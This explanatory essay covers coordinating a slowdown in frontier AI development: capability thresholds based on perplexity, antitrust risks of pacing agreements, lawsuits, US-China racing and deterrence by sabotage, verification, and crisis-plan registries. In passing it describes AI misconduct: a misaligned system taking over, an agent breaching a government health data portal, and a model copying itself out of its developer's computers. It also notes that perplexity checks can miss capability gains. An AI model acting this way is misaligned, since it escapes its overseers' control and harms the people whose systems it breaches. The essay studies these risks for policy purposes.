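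A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. OpenAI presents this as a common standard meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind their competitors.

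The proposal leaves out most of the implementation details in Amodei's plan. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who checks compliance or what happens to a company that breaks the rules. Altman himself called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

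OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives a one-in-eight chance to each piece of text that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's idea builds on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

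Companies cut text into pieces differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰. If one model cuts the passage into 20 pieces, its perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other cuts it into 30, its perplexity is 2², or 4, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing the exponent, 60, by the number of letters instead of the number of pieces would correct this, but the companies would also have to use the same text.

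According to InfoCom's summary of a TechCrunch report, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer close to a limit could therefore make its model more capable without changing its perplexity score. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them.

### Why the law distrusts a promise to do less

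Suppose two brickmakers each sell 100 bricks a week at $1. If both cut production to 80 and the price rises to $1.50, each takes in $120 instead of $100, while builders pay more for fewer bricks. The brickmakers can do this without discussing prices, so courts view an agreement to restrict output much like an agreement to fix prices.

Developers could profit from an AI slowdown in a similar way. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until a rival's better model replaces it. If that happens after six months, the developer makes a profit of $200 million on each model, or $400 million a year. If all developers agree to slow down and each model lasts nine months, the developer makes $800 million per model, or nearly $1.1 billion a year. Its annual profit more than doubles even if nobody spends the extra three months on safety.

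The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or to restrict output for its own sake, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved those benefits with less harm.

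Holland & Knight considers the choice between these approaches decisive for a pacing agreement. If a court saw the agreement as a naked restriction of output, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. The firm contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the joint research plan much more favorably, but that plan would also do less to slow a race.

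Companies might rely on the ancillary-restraints defence, which allows rivals to restrict one another if the restriction is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Someone who buys a bakery, for example, may require the seller not to open another one next door for two years, since the purchase would otherwise be worth much less. Two AI companies could test a new safeguard together and agree not to release the models under test until they had the results. A general promise to improve models more slowly is harder to defend this way, because slowing down would be the whole purpose of the agreement.

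The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection, which Holland & Knight calls partial. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the authorities, someone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, not the usual triple damages. Companies that jointly developed a test for deceptive models could probably benefit. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict a partner's other research, as an agreement to slow down would.

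Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage cooperation that a court might allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they are demonstrably beneficial. Lawyers tend to advise against a meeting whose legality is unclear, because a company doesn't risk a lawsuit by skipping it.

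Companies can lawfully hold back without agreeing to do so, as the two firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. For example, Anthropic could delay a model, and OpenAI could then independently delay its own. This carries the least legal risk, but the companies cannot promise each other anything.

Public announcements fall between independent decisions and agreements. In Lawfare, Felstead quotes a leading company as saying it expects to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and others could verify it. A court might read this as a forecast, or as an offer that a rival could accept by slowing down.

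### The carmakers who agreed not to be cleaner

In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a cartel with Daimler that did not involve price fixing. The three companies had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. They had also assured one another that none of them would compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

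An AI slowdown would resemble the carmakers' cartel in form, since rivals would again agree to restrict technical progress, but it could have the opposite effect on outsiders. The carmakers' agreement exposed the public to more pollution than competition might have. A slowdown could protect the public by lowering the risk of catastrophe, depending on what the companies did with the extra time.

The case is also a warning about safety standards. A common minimum still lets a company do more, but if the companies also promised one another not to exceed it, they would remove the pressure that Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could agree to such a limit at these meetings without slowing down at all.

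The Commission told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was allowed, such as standardising the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank and jointly developing software to dose the liquid. AI companies could likewise share a test or a format for incident reports while remaining free to build safer models than their rivals.

### Can safety count as a benefit to competition?

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for an agreement among competitors. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful, an argument the Society could take to Congress instead. It also held that exceptions for dangerous goods would practically repeal the statute.

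Defenders of an AI pact can also argue that preventing a catastrophe protects competition, because a disaster that destroyed the economy would destroy the market for AI too. Suppose competition is worth 1 unit a year to customers, the discount rate is 5%, and there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that ends the market forever. The expected present value of competition to customers is then 1/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 16.7. If a pact removed the risk but made competition worth 10% less each year, that value would rise to 0.9/0.05, or 18.

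On these figures, the pact is worthwhile if the annual risk is above about 0.56%. A court would have to estimate that risk and how much of it the pact removed, and experts disagree about both. Before that, the companies would have to persuade the court to use the rule of reason. They would avoid the engineers' mistake of claiming that competition is bad, but they would still be asking judges to approve a private limit on a dangerous product, which the Supreme Court was plainly unwilling to do.

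### Two lawsuits with opposite aims

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

The subscribers object to companies taking a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". According to Scripps News, they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could kill everyone if private, self-serving agreements controlled its safety. So the subscribers can accept that AI is extremely dangerous and still sue to stop a joint slowdown.

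The subscribers' evidence includes the executives' public agreement with Amodei on 12 September and the employees' statement in July. The statement is weak evidence of a conspiracy because the employees were asking the government to act, and US law generally protects such joint requests. The executives' enthusiastic replies to his essay show that they shared an aim, but the subscribers will need to show that the executives agreed on something more definite, such as how much each company would slow down.

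They would also have to estimate how good the models would have become without a slowdown. If the slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million people, a year's damages would be $120 million, which courts would triple to $360 million.

The claim about accountability is strongest where a company would have to pay for the harm it caused. Each company then has reason to be careful, and a joint arrangement could let all of them use a weak common standard as an excuse. The claim is less convincing for a catastrophe whose victims could never collect damages. A company may also be less careful acting alone than under a common rule. For example, Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait by itself, which is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

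SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. The subscribers opposed both moves in October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to separate the company's part of the case. The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether the companies had an illegal agreement.

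On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups accuse the companies of violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including their computers.

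Three companies and SpaceXAI therefore face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for carrying on. The two claims don't contradict each other legally. If a judge ordered all five companies to stop, each could comply without making a deal with a competitor. But the order would not bind developers outside the case, who could use the pause to catch up.

### Who would benefit from an exemption?

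David Sacks complains that Anthropic and OpenAI want special treatment, in effect accusing them of duopoly, a market with two dominant suppliers. Yet he also suggests that they agree not to build superintelligence. That is among the riskiest things they could do under the Sherman Act, because the two leaders would be agreeing to withhold a product. The agreement might also achieve little, since a third company could soon overtake them.

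Critics of large companies reach a similar conclusion about an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse" but accept that safety talks can go ahead if they are suitably structured. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition.

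A law that covers every company carries a related risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. It can do this openly, through requirements that cost large companies little relative to their revenue. If safety testing costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on testing, while a company with $500 million spends 10%. The requirement may make both companies' models safer and still drive the smaller company out of the market.

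Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why the industry's leaders would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule could not both ruin the leaders and benefit them, so which complaint applies depends on the rule's details.

Some details of Amodei's proposal count against the charge of regulatory capture. Companies seeking legal protection usually ask for immunity from lawsuits and a federal rule that overrides state laws, and he proposes neither. The compulsory wait could count for or against the charge, because it applies to a model with "significantly higher" capabilities but the baseline is unspecified. If the law compared each model with the best one already in existence, the leader would have to wait while a follower that only caught up would not. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, everyone would wait,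 and the leader would keep more of its lead.

### A waiver, supervised talks or a statute

Lawmakers and officials could make a joint slowdown lawful in three main ways.

| | Narrow waiver | Supervised talks | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes possible | Rivals agree on listed safety matters | Rivals agree under official oversight | Each company follows the same rule without agreeing to it |
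| Who is bound | Companies that join | Companies that join | Every developer the law covers |
| If a company breaks the terms | Its partners can stop cooperating | Officials can also withdraw protection | The state can fine it or block its model |
| Main danger | Talks spread to prices and products | Officials favour the companies in the room | The industry captures the rules, or the rules go out of date |

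Congress has passed narrow antitrust exemptions before. A 2015 law let companies share information about cyberattacks, though not for purposes such as fixing prices. A similar law for AI could cover information about dangerous incidents and testing methods. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggests that the antitrust agencies could help without Congress by issuing guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. But such guidance would not stop subscribers from suing, and an American waiver would not protect companies from fines in Europe.

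Official supervision makes it harder for companies to use safety talks as a cover for other business, but encouragement from officials does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price, even though they argued that the government had known and approved. They would have needed authority from Congress.

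Such authority may already exist for part of the problem. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they carry out a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement for national defence. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and officials monitor the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. An administration could try to use it for AI, but it would have to connect a slowdown with national defence. Trump has so far treated slower development as a threat to America's position.

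Which approach would work depends on the companies' incentives. If each would prefer to slow down as long as the others did (an assurance game), a waiver that let them talk, or an official who could confirm their plans, might be enough. If each would gain by racing ahead whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma), they would also need a penalty for breaking their word.

Antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to arrange that penalty privately. Courts won't enforce an illegal cartel's contract, so a company can break an unlawful pacing agreement without fear of being sued by its partners for breach. Congress could write an antitrust waiver that makes the contract enforceable, but companies could still refuse to sign. By statute, the government can impose the penalty on every company, including a new one that hopes to profit while the others hold back.

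The statute also solves the cartel problem most cleanly, because companies that obey a law don't need to agree among themselves, but it is harder to obtain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. However, Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house.

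A permanent statute could also go out of date quickly. A capability threshold written in January might be too loose by December, or might restrict models that researchers had since learned to make safe. Amodei would let an authority extend the waiting period at its discretion, which makes the law easier to adapt but gives companies a reason to lobby the authority. Congress could limit both dangers by requiring the authority to publish the evidence for each threshold and making the thresholds expire unless renewed.

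## Can rival states coordinate without trusting each other?

Congress could pass a law that slowed every AI developer in the United States, but it would not bind developers in China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the most powerful AI might end up with a government that is less careful about safety or gives its people less freedom. This is the main argument for treating AI as a national race.

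### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. That same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

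People who want to race can accept that the technology is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, give an example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own country's survival would build it, even though this would also risk everyone else's survival.

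A lead might also help with safety. Aschenbrenner hoped that a country far enough ahead could use part of its lead to slow down for alignment research at the critical moment. Researchers may also need highly capable models to learn how to align them, in which case slowing all AI development would delay the solution along with the danger.

Some evidence also supports the fear of a Chinese lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba. The Chinese company's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

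### Would winning be worth it?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They first accept, as advocates of racing usually assume, that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be.

Even then, they argue, racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. They list five largely independent ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system could take over, or people could misuse an aligned one. A frightened rival could start a war. Rapid changes could add up until society collapsed, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. If each had a 4% chance, the total risk would be about 18%. Solving alignment would remove only the first risk and leave about 15%. Addressing the others requires treaties,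 laws and new institutions, and there isn't enough time to develop these during a race.

Racing also makes alignment harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Safety tests also lose most of their value, because a country that refuses to stop gains little from learning that it should. Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work therefore succeeds only if the leading country is willing to stop racing when necessary.

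Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain as much as advocates expect. A country might need to be far ahead of its rivals, not merely first, to dominate them. Followers can learn from the leader's models, steal them or sabotage its next one. Very rapid AI self-improvement could create a large lead, but that is also when people would be most likely to lose control of the AI.

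They use a series of tables to show how each step changes the strategic situation. The table below combines them. Each number is the value of an outcome to one country.

| | Racing advocates' view | With the costs of a race added | With doubts about a decisive win | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
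| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas, and the last is an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant in the third column, but it is still never worse than restraint. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3, and if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint nothing. Their conclusion therefore depends on the last column, where mutual restraint becomes more valuable because the two countries use the time to make AI safer together.

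With the figures in the last column, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint only to 3.5, the chance would have to be more than two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival would also need to know how large the differences between them are.

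They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still finds that China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and suggests that parts of the American technology industry have exaggerated the threat. This is evidence against assuming that China is racing, but it comes largely from public behaviour and can't rule out a secret project.

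### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would be extremely dangerous. To give the United States that advantage, a system would have to stop nuclear powers from retaliating. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it could finish.

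The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, none of them reassuring. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. It might keep the project secret, but that would be very hard because the data centres would be enormous. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but that would mean the race was too close to leave any time for safety. Better security would help stop spies from stealing the model and erasing the lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

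A decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely. The new system would have to overpower every army and every other AI system, which suggests a very sudden jump in ability. Safety methods that worked before the jump might fail after it. Even if the project kept control, the few people running it would have enormous power over their own country.

The danger of war could reverse the earlier comparison between a 10% risk from building and a 20% risk from holding back. If building also carried more than an 11% chance of provoking a war that the government considered equally bad, the total risk from building would exceed 20%.

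However, a government that expects its rivals to understand superintelligence eventually might still race before they do. Katzke and Futerman also address only a race for superintelligence, not the more common wish to stay ahead in technology generally. The two are hard to separate when the companies closest to superintelligence are also building commercial products.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

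Roussel and colleagues find that this is only one of four possible situations. In their model, a country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Three of the four match the earlier example with two firms. As the governments' fear of catastrophe grows, they go from racing, to pausing only if they trust each other, to pausing regardless. In the fourth, the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A race is most likely when the two countries are almost level.

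Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a joint pause currently look limited. They expect these conditions to improve as fear of AI grows, and cite petitions by researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the result depends on what the American and Chinese leaders believe, and public opinion is only indirect evidence of their beliefs.

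### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might restrain each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead into permanent dominance. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from seeking dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

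Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secret damage to a model in training and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying data centres. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. Countries could deliberately improve both abilities.

The hardest part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may be detecting a rival's project in time. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival's project succeeds. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this problem. Suppose a country needs three months to notice a dangerous project, decide what to do and disrupt it. It could stop a project that takes a year to become decisive, but if AI systems do the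 research and shorten that to six weeks, it would be too late.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry mainly about escalation. If developers learned to defend their systems against cyberattack, a missile strike might be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed a data centre was training a forbidden model might then fire on a nuclear power. The threat also fails to deter a state that doesn't take superintelligence seriously, because that state won't expect anyone to risk a war over a computer project.

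Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical task is to make such threats less dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests telling rivals in advance how a response would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting other countries see into them. These steps could make a war less likely, but they aren't evidence that the threat alone would deter countries.

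Deterrence would also weaken over time. As algorithms and chips improve, a developer could build the same system with a smaller data centre, which is harder to find and hit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage threats might still give states more time to cooperate, but are undecided whether that time is worth the risk of escalation.

### What inspectors could check

The other way to achieve restraint is an agreement that each side can verify. Verification would not have to be perfect. In the second column of the earlier table, a country gets 3 if both sides keep the agreement, 4 if it cheats unnoticed, and 1 if its rival notices and races too. Cheating therefore has a lower expected value than keeping the agreement if the chance of detection is above one third. In the first column, where a mutual race is worth 2, the chance would have to be above one half. Both thresholds assume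 that the rival finds out early enough to catch up.

Large projects are hard to hide. If each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling and networking, 100,000 of them use 150 megawatts. Satellites can photograph a site that size and the power lines leading to it. A state that wanted to cheat could divide the chips among 100 less conspicuous buildings, each using 1.5 megawatts, but it would then have to train one model across all of them.

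| What inspectors could check | How they might do it | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them at the factory and track their sale | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Large data centres | Use satellites and visits | Many small sites linked together |
| Power use | Read meters and measure heat | What the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Examine records and code at declared sites | Runs at undeclared sites |
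| Research on algorithms | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Small experiments and unwritten ideas |

Inspectors also need a way to check what a known cluster of chips is doing, but neither country would trust a monitoring device that the other had made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. It fingerprints all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, which produces evidence of how the cluster used its computing power. Inspectors would still have to work out from this evidence whether the owner had followed the rules, and the method wouldn't help them find undeclared clusters.

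An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a country is complying with an arms agreement may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research that attributes the rarity of arms control to this conflict between openness and security. The conflict is mildest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't something the rest of the economy depends on.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. This is the least convincing part of their case for verification. Companies train their most capable models to sell them, often with the same kinds of chips that run their existing products. A forbidden project might differ from the next commercial model only in size. An agreement could limit size if inspectors could see how much computing power each training run used.

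Better algorithms would gradually undermine such a limit. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch more and more sites.

A lasting halt might therefore have to cover research as well as chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and spying. Scher says some are not ready to use and others may turn out to be undesirable. Search warrants also depend on local police and courts, so they could hardly reassure a foreign government that suspected those institutions of helping to hide the research.

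### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped draft the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

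The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials apparently believed the Americans were cheating too. In an assurance game, a false belief like that is enough to make a state abandon restraint, and inspectors might have corrected it.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 meant that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't need to trust each other to comply. The two countries agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases to count missiles and watched them being destroyed. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

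Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Inspections had worked for the missiles both sides declared, but they could not guarantee that neither side would build a new kind later.

AI resembles both cases in some ways. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, so the Soviet deception may make AI agreements look more hopeless than they are. Research on algorithms is much more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and most of it has peaceful uses.

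The missile treaty, however, may make verification look too easy. Unlike AI models, missiles have no civilian use and can't be copied in seconds. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither would have lost everything if the other had hidden a few missiles. The Soviet germ programme didn't give Moscow control of the world. If one secret AI project could give a country that control, governments would need a much better chance of catching it early than either treaty gave them.

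### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. After President Xi Jinping met President Trump in the United States later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

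The US and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The announcement gave no opening date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would reveal, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither this exchange nor the incident channel, which he said they were still establishing, would slow development.

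The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

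Trump opposes putting brakes on American AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government has not consistently acted on that view. It has repeatedly loosened the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the export controls. The combination makes sense if a longer lead gives the United States time to slow down without falling behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the pressure to race is greatest when the two countries are nearly equal, so a wider gap also reduces that pressure. But the follower may race anyway if it still sees a chance of catching up. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count.

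Beijing, which dismissed the American proposals as a Cold War tactic, has its own reasons for suspicion. Amodei's plan brings in China only after the democracies have agreed among themselves. Katzke and Futerman point out that in 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese leaders could reasonably ask whether a pause that began with those democracies would keep China permanently in second place.

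If they believed it would, the case for joint restraint would fail for China even if it held for the United States. Suppose mutual restraint is worth only 2 to China instead of the 5 in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last column, and the other values stay the same. Racing is then better for China by 1, however much it trusts the United States to hold back. More inspectors would not change that, but Washington might change it by offering to relax the export controls in stages as China admitted inspectors. However, every shipment of chips would also leave China better equipped to race if the agreement collapsed.

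## Which forms of coordination avoid a single point of failure?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Such talks carry little danger but hardly slow a race. Arrangements that would do more usually give some power to a central body, which could fail. We can compare these arrangements by whether they remove a developer's gain from cutting corners, and by how much harm follows if the central body makes a mistake, falls under the control of the companies it oversees, or gets hacked.

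### Shared reports, shared research and plans for a crisis

In the loosest form of coordination, developers share accident reports and safety research. A company whose AI agents escape from a test might report the incident to a shared office, which removes the company's name and sends the lesson to other developers. Nuclear power and aviation already have such systems, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes efforts to adapt them to AI.

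Sharing research doesn't remove the gain from cutting corners and may increase it. In the earlier example with two firms, going fast against a careful rival raised a firm's expected prize by 0.165V. Suppose shared research halves the risk of disaster, to 2.5% for a careful firm and 10% for a fast one. The gain from going fast is then 0.8 × 0.9V − 0.5 × 0.975V, or about 0.23V. If the firms would lose little beyond the prize in a disaster, both still go fast, but the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 10%. Shared research is therefore worth having even if the race continues.

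A failure at the common office would do limited harm, because every developer would still have its own safeguards. The worst case is probably a break-in, since a list of unrepaired faults would be very useful to an attacker.

Reports help after an accident, but companies also need to know what to do during one. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies deal almost entirely with prevention. They set conditions under which a company must tighten its own safeguards or hold back a model. Other companies, cloud providers and governments can't learn from them how the company would act if prevention failed, and organisations have no agreed way to pass an alarm to one another.

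In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. Nobody could be sure how serious this was, and the people who had to respond would be discussing it for the first time.

Mengesha proposes a registry of crisis plans. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. If two developers planned to have a cloud provider cut off a runaway model, but the provider planned to wait for a court order, comparing the plans would reveal the conflict before an emergency.

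The evidence for this is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Companies would learn more about one another's plans from a registry, but not where the threshold is. Mengesha also admits that companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone overconfident.

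### A minimum that companies may exceed

If someone enforces a common minimum standard, falling below it no longer pays. Companies can still race by doing exactly the minimum.

An industry can write such rules itself under government supervision. Lawfare suggests copying FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves with binding rules that the government can approve or change. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some risk management. But membership is voluntary, and the forum has no legal authority or government oversight.

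If a shared safety standard sets its minimum too low, careful developers can still exceed it, so this mistake is less dangerous than it would be in a merged project. A flawed safety test is worse, because every developer may trust it. Companies that gained control of the standard-setting process could also raise the cost of compliance to keep out newcomers.

### Promises that take effect together

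A conditional commitment binds a company only once enough others have joined. Suppose five companies are each considering three extra months of safety testing. Each company that delays loses 4 units of value but makes the world safer, which is worth 1.5 units to each of the five. A company that delays alone therefore has a net loss of 2.5. If all five delay, each has a net gain of 3.5 (7.5 − 4). But a company that doesn't delay while the other four do gains 6, so without an agreement nobody delays.

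Each company could sign a promise that takes effect only if all five sign, so signing carries no risk of delaying alone. If the other four have signed, the fifth gets 3.5 by signing and nothing by refusing, so it signs. But one company that refuses anyway can block the whole agreement.

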